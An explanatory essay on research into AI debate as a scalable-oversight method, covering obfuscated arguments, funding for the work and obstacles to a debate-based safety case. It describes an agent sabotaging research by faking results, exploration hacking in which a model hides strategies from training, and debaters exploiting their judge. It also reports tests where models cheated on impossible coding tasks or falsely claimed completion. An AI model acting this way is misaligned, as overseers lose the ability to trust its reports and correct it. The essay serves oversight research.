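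Researchers can run human experiments now because people can already hold long debates. Barnes was excited about more empirical work on making debate work in practice and "a bit less excited about pure theory work", but thought that a mixture of the two could help. For example, researchers could ask experts to write honest arguments for a few dozen difficult questions, then calculate each argument's fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily hidden errors could overturn it. If most of the arguments were short and stable, that would be the first real support for Barnes's second hope.

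## The people and money behind debate research

Judging by the names on the published work, very few people have worked on obfuscated arguments at any one time. Three researchers at OpenAI wrote the original debate proposal in 2018, four led the 2019 experiments, and two of them reported the problem in 2020. Six people wrote the three papers on debate protocols designed to withstand it. Much more money for AI safety became available in 2025 and 2026, but most of it supports other work.

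### The OpenAI team

The 2019 work that Barnes and colleagues describe took two quarters. Its four main researchers therefore spent at most two person-years on it, not counting the time of the contractors who took part in the debates.

A year later, Barnes and Christiano listed only themselves as researchers and named six helpers and four contractors who had worked with them. Of the other two researchers from 2019, Irving was now listed among those who commented on drafts, and Long Ouyang was no longer named. Neither account gives a budget or the number of hours anyone worked.

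### The first theoretical replies

Barnes was still at OpenAI when Filan published their interview in April 2021. The first protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments, doubly-efficient debate, did not appear at a conference until 2024, more than three years after Barnes and Christiano described the problem. Brown-Cohen and two coauthors, all of whom had worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that paper.

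Meanwhile, researchers at New York University and Anthropic ran debate experiments on reading tasks, and a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, presented debate between AI systems as the speaker's main research agenda. Elad Hazan and three co-authors published a theoretical paper in 2023 on how to learn good strategies in very large games, including debate. None of this work produced a protocol against obfuscation. Even in July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that earlier theory on the design of debate protocols consisted mainly of two papers, the 2018 proposal and doubly-efficient debate.

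The same three people wrote the 2025 preprint on prover-estimator debate. Irving had left DeepMind in December 2023 for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where he started in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls thinking the move meant setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy, a view he later called "a bad take". By the end of his time there, about a fifth of his technical advising was on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and the rest was on AISI's other research.

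The group grew in 2026. Lijie Chen (UC Berkeley), Jiawei Li (UT Austin) and Zhiyang Xun (UT Austin) corrected the 2025 theorem. In October they and Brown-Cohen published the simpler protocol and the lower bounds. Brown-Cohen is the only person who worked on all three protocols.

Brown-Cohen and Piliouras did this work at Google DeepMind, and Irving did his part at AISI. The July paper and the October paper by Li and colleagues both acknowledge the same funding for Li and Xun. Li was funded by a grant to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Xun was funded by a US National Science Foundation institute for the foundations of machine learning. Chen and colleagues at MIT, who studied how to check a single AI system without a debate, acknowledge AISI's Alignment Project and a fellowship for one of the authors. None of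 the papers lists the amounts.

### British grants from 2025

AISI opened its first Challenge Fund in early 2025. The programme was worth £5 million, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund* gives a range of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund could support 25 projects at the maximum. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists alignment as one of four priority areas, along with preventing misuse, controlling AI systems that might not be trustworthy, and making society more resilient.

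The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, was larger. It began with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners later raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, which its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives as $7.5 million. Irving and the other founders of his next organisation, Resolution, call the Alignment Project a £30 million project.

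Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

Debate's share of this money is unclear. Many of the alignment questions in the programme's research agenda concern debate and other forms of scalable oversight. But UK AISI said it covered some topics in more detail largely because its own teams and collaborators had already worked on them, and that the extra detail did not mean those topics were more important. The funded projects cover mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. UK AISI described three when it announced the awards, and none was about debate. The closest was Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The other two were about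 the economics of incentives and more predictable ways to train models.

When AISI announced the awards, it expected to open another round that summer. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still planned other academic grants.

### Resolution

Irving left AISI in 2026 to help found Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. The seven named founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop. They announced the organisation in June and aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By comparison, the 2019 debate experiments had four main researchers.

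The founders wanted to raise $100–150 million at first. They planned to seek at least ten times as much if they could show that AI systems helped them explore many research questions in parallel. Much of the money would pay for computing, since they expected most of their impact to come from automated research.

In July, Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported the first grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the terms. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The guaranteed amount is near the bottom of the founders' target range, while the full grant would exceed that range. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers and for infrastructure shared across the field. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder,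 and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder, Coefficient Giving, calls the $160 million its largest AI safety grant ever. That is nearly as much as the $168 million it committed in 2024 to all its work on technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The annual total rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expected it to pass $1 billion in 2026.

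Debate is only one part of Resolution's programme. The founders list it under scalable oversight, next to amplification and Scientist AI. They are also interested in four other areas:

- learning theory, which studies what neural networks learn and why
- heuristic arguments, which aim to explain what a model knows and estimate the chance of rare failures
- game theory, including the design of incentives
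- personas, or patterns in a model's behaviour that can be described in simple terms

Resolution's founders wrote that they knew of no single approach highly likely to succeed, so they wanted to pursue many at once. They also expected research in each area to help the others. For example, a debate protocol is useless if honest play is the best strategy but training never finds it, and learning theory might show when that happens. Resolution has not published how much it will spend on debate.

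### The shortage of experienced researchers

Resolution's founders acknowledged that "one of the bottlenecks to deploying funding is the shortage of experienced researchers", particularly people who could join the founding teams of new organisations. They added that Resolution might make the shortage worse by trying to recruit the same people. It did not plan to hire researchers who still needed substantial mentoring, and the founders worried that this could leave fewer opportunities for people early in their careers.

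Coefficient Giving similarly said that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own lack of staff was the main limit on its impact. Both organisations were hiring when they wrote this, which gave them a reason to emphasise the shortage, but their spending suggests that they believe it. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities. Coefficient Giving gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

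Funders may be short of people who can direct researchers, even though the Alignment Project received 800 applications and turned down more than nine in ten. An application doesn't show that someone can lead a new research group, and AISI has not said how many more projects it would have funded with a larger budget. Researchers who can do good work under someone else's direction may be short of grants at the same time.

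### Resources and results, year by year

| Period | People and money | Results on debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Three authors at OpenAI | The original proposal |
| 2019 | Four main researchers at OpenAI, with contractors | Structured debate and cross-examination |
| 2020 | Two researchers, six helpers and at least four contractors | The report on obfuscated arguments |
| 2021–2023 | Teams at New York University, Anthropic and elsewhere | Mostly experiments on reading tasks |
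| 2024 | Three authors | Conference paper on doubly-efficient debate |
| 2025 | The same three authors; £5 million Challenge Fund; Alignment Project opens with £15 million | First version of prover-estimator debate |
| 2026 | Three more authors on the protocol papers; Alignment Project reaches £27 million; Resolution receives up to $160 million | Corrected theorem, protocols for checking a single system, a simpler debate protocol and lower bounds |

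Resolution's grant can't explain the corrected theorem, which appeared in the same month as the grant and which Irving had worked on at AISI. The October paper lists no author as employed by Resolution and doesn't acknowledge funding from it. The grant, the largest sum in the table, came too late to explain most of the results, and there is no sign that it paid for the rest.

The smaller grants may have helped, since they supported the MIT group and two of the three people who corrected the theorem. But nobody knows what these researchers would have done without the grants. They might have written the same papers with other funding, or worked on problems unrelated to AI.

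There is also no comparison group for measuring the effect of money, such as a second field with the same problem and similar researchers but a different budget. Several things changed at once in 2025 and 2026. For example, AI systems became much better at mathematics, which could have made theorists faster regardless of their funding.

Results may also depend on researchers' interest as much as on funding. The stability condition in the 2025 preprint connected debate to older work in complexity theory, which may have attracted Chen, Li and Xun more than any grant did. Interest can also bring in funding. The preprint appeared in June, a month before the Alignment Project opened with a research agenda that included many questions about debate. Irving, who helped write the preprint, was AISI's chief scientist at the time. So work on debate was already shaping what funders asked for before their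 grants could produce results.

The years between 2020 and 2024 are especially hard to interpret because the published record rarely shows who tried and failed. If a dozen theorists had spent those years on obfuscated arguments and found nothing, the table would look much the same as if nobody had tried. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the problem was very hard or may only have needed more people.

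The Alignment Project could eventually provide better evidence. AISI shortlisted 41 projects that it did not fund, and in a few years someone could compare what those applicants achieved with the work of the 60 who received grants. The comparison would be most informative for projects close to the cut-off, where reviewers saw little difference in quality. There are probably too few debate projects in each group to compare separately, so it would measure the effect of grants on alignment research in general.

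## Whether the obstacle shows that theory is the limit

We can't tell from the funding record whether debate research lacked money or ideas, but the nature of the problem is another kind of evidence. If obfuscated arguments follow from the mathematics of limited computation, more spending might seem pointless until somebody finds the right theorem. Whether it is depends partly on what "limited by theory" means.

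### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that theory limits progress on debate could mean any of these:

- Money cannot help at all, because nobody can buy the missing insight.
- Money for more experiments cannot help, although money for theorists might.
- The next thing debate needs is a theorem or a definition, whoever pays for it.

Each claim needs different evidence. Judging whether money can help at all requires looking at what happened when more theorists joined the work. The value of further experiments depends on what researchers learned from past ones and which open questions a new one could help answer. Deciding whether a theorem or definition should come next requires going through the unsolved problems and working out what kind of work would solve them.

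The claim that the next step must be theoretical is much weaker than the claim that money can't help. Bridge builders may need an engineer's calculation before they can pour any concrete, but they can still get the calculation sooner by hiring a second engineer.

### An argument in four premises

To get from obfuscated arguments to the conclusion that money can't help, a person needs four premises:

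1. Obfuscated arguments succeed because debaters have limited computing power, not because the people in the experiments argued badly.
2. More experiments of the same kind would not remove the problem.
3. This problem, and not some other, is what holds debate back.
4. Theory advances at much the same speed however much money or staff it gets.

Without the last premise, the argument shows at most that somebody should do theory next. Resolution's founders, for example, think that AI companies neglect theory, but they set out to raise at least $100 million to pursue it, so they evidently believe that funding can advance theory.

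### Whether limited computation is to blame

Many debates in 2019 failed because of poor execution, as when online workers rushed or honest debaters ran out of characters. But poor execution doesn't explain the RSA-2048 example, where even a perfect debater can't say which range contains a factor. More generally, the lower bound that Li and colleagues proved implies that if an argument is unstable and people are treated as black boxes, no amount of practice will give Bob an efficient method that always finds the flaw.

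This worst-case result proves that hard cases exist, but not that debaters will often meet them. Worst-case results can make a problem look harder than it usually is. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest round trip through a set of places, yet Helsgaun found the shortest one through 24,978 places in Sweden. Real arguments may also have features that help an expert find the flaw.

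There are reasons to expect the problem to be common, though. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation emerged naturally in those experiments and take this as a sign that debaters will tend towards it in some settings.

Training could make obfuscated arguments more common. Suppose an untrained model happens to use one in one debate out of a hundred and wins. Training reinforces whatever produced the win, so the model will probably use such arguments more often. A low rate among people or untrained models is therefore only weak evidence that the rate will be low after training.

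Irving explained the mechanism to 80,000 Hours by saying that a model may be good at producing evidence for a false claim and bad at producing the counterevidence that should outweigh it, in which case the false claim wins by default. He thought that any method in which AI systems help supervise each other had "a pretty good shot" at running into this once the systems surpass people, but he wasn't certain.

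The premise is therefore right about the cause. But the argument also depends on the problem being common, because an obstacle that affects one question in ten thousand would hardly slow the field's progress. How common it is remains an empirical question.

### Whether more experiments could remove it

Paid experiments showed that a dishonest debater could create the problem on purpose. They also exposed other flaws, and Barnes and Christiano published a list of at least seven, from evasive answers to probabilities that depend on each other, with a solution for each. Without this work, theorists would have had only a general worry about limited debaters instead of a specific problem to solve.

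Good debate rules sometimes came from trial and error. Cross-examination did come from complexity theory, but the team arrived at structured debate by watching dishonest debaters avoid the subject. A defender of the premise would therefore be oversimplifying to say that experiments find problems and theory solves them.

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot flaws, or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without checking it through debate. An experiment could help find the restricted class. Researchers could give physicists a few hundred long arguments, tell them that each has a false conclusion, and time how long they take to find the error. If the physicists found errors within minutes in arguments based on energy but searched for days in arguments based on forces,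 judges could accept long arguments based on energy and distrust those based on forces, which would partly solve the problem without a theorem.

Such an experiment needs questions with known answers that the judge can't work out alone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest two sources in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. One is tasks that an expert can grade easily but a non-expert can't, like the physics questions of 2019. The other is research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, so the model can't have seen the solution.

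The premise is more plausible if "the same kind" means debates about a hidden story. Those experiments gave debaters little chance to hide a flaw, so repeating them would reveal little about obfuscation. Larger models wouldn't necessarily help either. Irving thinks today's models debate too badly to show how superhuman ones would behave.

He described three ways to study systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can train the most advanced model they have, design a small experiment that contains an obstacle they expect later, or write down a mathematical model. The 2019 experiments fit the second approach well. People who knew physics stood in for superhuman AI, and the obstacle appeared years before any AI system could hold such a debate. So the claim that funding experiments cannot help is the easiest of the three claims to reject.

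### What else stands in the way of debate

Even a complete solution to obfuscation might not make debate usable. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Irving and three colleagues at AISI set out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. After a fixed time, such as 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. They keep training the agent through debate while it works.

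The safety case depends on four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
- An agent that plays this well answers honestly almost all the time.
- The agent stays this honest while the company uses it.
- The few errors that remain can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Obfuscated arguments cast doubt on the claim that playing debate well means answering honestly. Irving and his colleagues call them the main reason a debate might reach a different result than a full examination of the argument tree would. But they also describe several problems that would remain even if debaters couldn't obfuscate.

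#### Systematic human error

Random mistakes by human judges should average out over many training games, but systematic mistakes will not, and training will reward the agent for exploiting them. A better protocol may not help, since a recursive debate only aims to reproduce the verdict people would reach if they checked every branch. The AISI team expected good human judgment to be among the hardest parts of the case.

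In an example that Bowkis and colleagues give from AI safety research, a judge has to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a new and stronger agent is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Experts may disagree. Dividing the question into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge, but one part may contain the whole disagreement.

#### Training that misses the honest equilibrium

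A theorem may show that honesty is the best strategy, but training can still settle on a worse one. The AISI team worried most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

One test would be to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence that she had not been exploration hacking. The team listed several such ideas but didn't know how to get a reliable guarantee, and called this a major gap.

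#### Exploitation of the judge

Human judgments are expensive, so a model usually replaces the human judge during training. Debaters can then learn which arguments that model scores highly. When Kenton and colleagues trained only one debater, Alice, she learned to impersonate the judge. The other debater, Bob, later won debates with long, baseless critiques.

Irving compared this with Go. A program that trains only against one opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. He said he had picked up bad habits himself by playing too many games against weak opponents. If a judge stays the same while the debaters improve, the debaters may likewise learn tricks that beat that judge.

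#### Terms that change their meaning

The AISI team also noted that a debater could define a word differently in different subclaims. The OpenAI team addressed this problem in 2019 with cross-examination, which the newer prover-estimator debate doesn't include. Nobody has yet combined the two methods.

The obstacles call for different kinds of work:

| Obstacle | Work that might remove it |
|---|---|
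| Obfuscated arguments | New protocols or definitions; experiments on how often they occur |
| Systematic human error | Trial debates with known answers; better tools and selection for judges; rules that let debaters block questions people tend to get wrong |
| Training that misses the honest equilibrium | Learning theory; methods for inspecting a model's internals; tests on models that researchers have made to hold back |
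| Exploitation of the judge | Training experiments; stronger or regularly updated judges |
| Terms that change their meaning | A protocol that adds cross-examination to prover-estimator debate |

#### Which obstacle binds

There is a case for working on obfuscation first, because a guarantee that training finds the best strategy is valuable only if that strategy is honest. If the best strategy is obfuscation, better training makes the model better at deception. The safety case sketch similarly warns that more exploration doesn't necessarily help when the reward is bad.

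But solving it first would not be enough, because debate needs all of these conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 50% chance of solving obfuscation, a 50% chance of getting good enough human judgments and a 20% chance of making training reach the honest equilibrium. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 5%. Solving obfuscation would raise it to 10%, while solving the training problem would raise it to 25%. Without knowing the real numbers, nobody can say that obfuscation is the most important constraint.

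The answer also depends on how many errors a developer can tolerate. Suppose the agent in the datacentre takes 1,000 actions per run and needs at least 50 bad ones to sabotage the research. If debate misses bad actions 2% of the time and the errors are independent, the agent will almost never reach 50. If debate misses them 5% of the time, the agent will reach 50 in about half of all runs. The missing fact is again a measurement, because a developer might go ahead without a better protocol if obfuscation affected 2% of actions but could not if it affected 5%.

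When the AISI team wrote the sketch in 2025, they believed that prover-estimator debate could avoid obfuscated arguments, at least when the arguments are stable. Later lower bounds show how much that condition limits the result. But the team's 2025 list of open problems already included tests with people and models, exploration hacking, settings where a single mistake could be disastrous, and the step from honest answers to good behaviour. Most of that work isn't about protocol design.

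### Whether money and staff speed up theory

The claim that money can't help at all depends on this premise. The years before 2025 provide little support for it, because so few theorists worked on the problem that their slow progress doesn't show what a larger group would have achieved.

Later work counts against it, because three additional people with the right training made a visible difference. Within sixteen months of the first version of prover-estimator debate, Chen, Li and Xun had corrected its main theorem and, with Brown-Cohen, published the simpler protocol and the lower bound.

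The mathematics they used was older than debate research, and the proof that the new protocol catches a dishonest Alice takes about a page. Debate research had lacked someone who knew both the problem and this area of complexity theory. Funders can't guarantee an insight by a certain date, but they can pay people with that knowledge to look at the problem.

In 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi, none of whom co-authored the debate protocols, required that a result survive a small fraction of wrong answers. Li and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their own condition. For example, if a result survives errors in any 1% of the answers, its fractional block sensitivity is at most on the order of 100. Two groups reached closely related definitions at about the same time, which also suggests that specialists who tried could find the idea.

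This evidence is limited because the newcomers started from the 2025 preprint and may have needed its notion of stability to connect debate to the older work. Without it, five more theorists in 2021 might have found nothing. Adding people who didn't know complexity theory would probably have done little at any time.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the world had not yet treated alignment as a problem worth giving to the best researchers from other fields. He said he hadn't fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years earlier, although he had helped invent debate. He was recruiting theorists for Resolution at the time, so he had a reason to say that new people could make quick progress. But his admission about his own understanding fits the record, which shows that few people had studied the problem closely.

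He also suggested that whether more money would help depends on how deep the missing mathematics is. If it is shallow, a good definition could lead to progress within six months or a year, but if it requires decades of deep theory, no amount of money will produce it soon. The results so far have been fairly shallow. The next ones may be harder, because the lower bound applies to every protocol that treats people as black boxes.

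The lower bound is the best support for the claim that the next step is theoretical. Lower bounds can be useful because they show researchers which approaches to abandon. Irving's example is P versus NP, where some of the best-known results are proofs that whole families of methods cannot settle the question. For debate, the lower bound leaves researchers looking for a realistic assumption about people that is stronger than "they answer questions" and weaker than "we can read their code".

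Solving the problem of obfuscated arguments may require experiments as well as theory. A theorist could assume, for example, that people who misjudge one claim about buoyancy will misjudge related claims too. A debate protocol might exploit that pattern to find errors faster, but only if people really behave that way.

The other missing definition is of when a debater can quickly tell which branch contains a flaw. Barnes's fuller solution can't be turned into a theorem without it. Irving said that nobody had found a good mathematical description of a system that combines fast computation with a large stock of learned heuristics. Without one, theorists can describe the difference between a lemma about primality and a range of possible factors, but can't build a general protocol on that difference.

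### Whether results are too hard to check

Progress may also be slow because researchers can't easily tell whether an idea in alignment works. Bowkis and colleagues argue that most fields correct their mistakes through repeated trials. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers can't safely run the equivalent test, because it would mean deploying a powerful AI system in a situation where it could do serious harm.

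Irving contrasted this with work on making AI systems more capable. While developing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, researchers sometimes trained a version that seemed superhuman when it played itself but lost heavily to a person. They noticed, changed something and tried again. A capability failure produces a weak system, which people discover when they use it, whereas an alignment failure could produce a system that nobody gets a chance to fix.

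This explanation doesn't fit the early work on debate. The OpenAI team knew the answers to its physics questions, so it could see at the end of each debate whether the judge had been fooled. In about eighteen months it dealt with evasion, ambiguity, looping and several other tricks in quick succession, then got stuck on obfuscated arguments. The questions and verdicts were as easy to check as before, so a lack of feedback can't be why this problem was harder than the others.

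The comparison is imperfect because the team mostly tested its fixes against its own members and never published success rates, so some fixes may work less well than the team believed. But even this rough feedback showed that no fix for obfuscation worked.

The difficulty of checking answers explains other parts of the problem better. Nobody can observe whether honest debaters will beat obfuscated arguments once both sides know far more than any human. Theorists also cannot prove that a protocol's assumptions describe the models a company will train. These questions would be hard to settle however many people worked on them.

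Proofs ought to be the easiest results to check, but someone still has to read them. The corrected version of the prover-estimator theorem came out thirteen months after the original. Experts could have found the error from the preprint alone, given enough time. In this case, checking was limited partly by how many qualified people looked.

### What automated proof changes

AI systems have made some of this work much easier. When it launched in June 2026, Resolution pointed to frontier models' progress in mathematical research, mainly the recent refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

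Resolution's founders concluded that theory is a good subject to automate. A researcher running a thousand AI agents needs a way to discard their bad work, and the founders wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for this purpose. Irving made the same argument to 80,000 Hours. Models are best at tasks with a clear test of success, and a proof checker provides that test for proofs.

An automatic check matters because models don't reliably report their own failures. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said 29% of the time that it had completed the task. A formal proof checker's result doesn't depend on what a model says about its work.

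Some questions in debate research are ready for this treatment. The known bound on Bob's program grows with 8^q, and someone could ask an AI system to find a smaller bound or prove that none exists. An AI system could also have tried to turn the 2025 stability theorem into computer-checked code. The attempt would have failed because the theorem was wrong, and the failure might have exposed the mistake much earlier.

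This weakens the premise that more money does little to speed up theory. If computing time can produce theorems, a funder can buy attempts at a proof almost as directly as it buys experiments. Irving expects strongly diminishing returns to spending on any single area, so a hundred times the computing won't give a hundred times the progress. Even so, the pace of theoretical work depends more on funding than it did in 2020.

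It has become easier to prove or refute a statement that somebody has already written down, such as Erdős's unit distance conjecture. But nobody has stated a conjecture whose proof would solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because researchers haven't agreed on how to describe human judgment or a debater's heuristics. The Resolution founders wrote that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models didn't yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. They plan to have people supply that judgment while machines test the consequences.

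Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy tasks, where they may not. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Choosing a definition can be such a task. If people train models to propose definitions that reviewers like, any mistakes that survive will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice.

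Writing more papers may not reveal such a mistake. Suppose AI systems write ten papers that each support the safety of a debate protocol, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption about human judges, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 20%. Theoretical work on debate already shares an assumption of this kind, since all of it treats people as black boxes.

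Debate may not be able to resolve this. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on each other. The corrected version of prover-estimator debate, which appeared two months later, allows for errors that occur together. But it assumes the worst possible pattern of errors, so it can give very little reward to a sound conclusion that rests on many related studies.

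The 2018 result about PSPACE shows why this difficulty would remain even if proofs were easy to produce. The result is correct, and a proof checker would accept it, but it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which hides the problem of obfuscated arguments.
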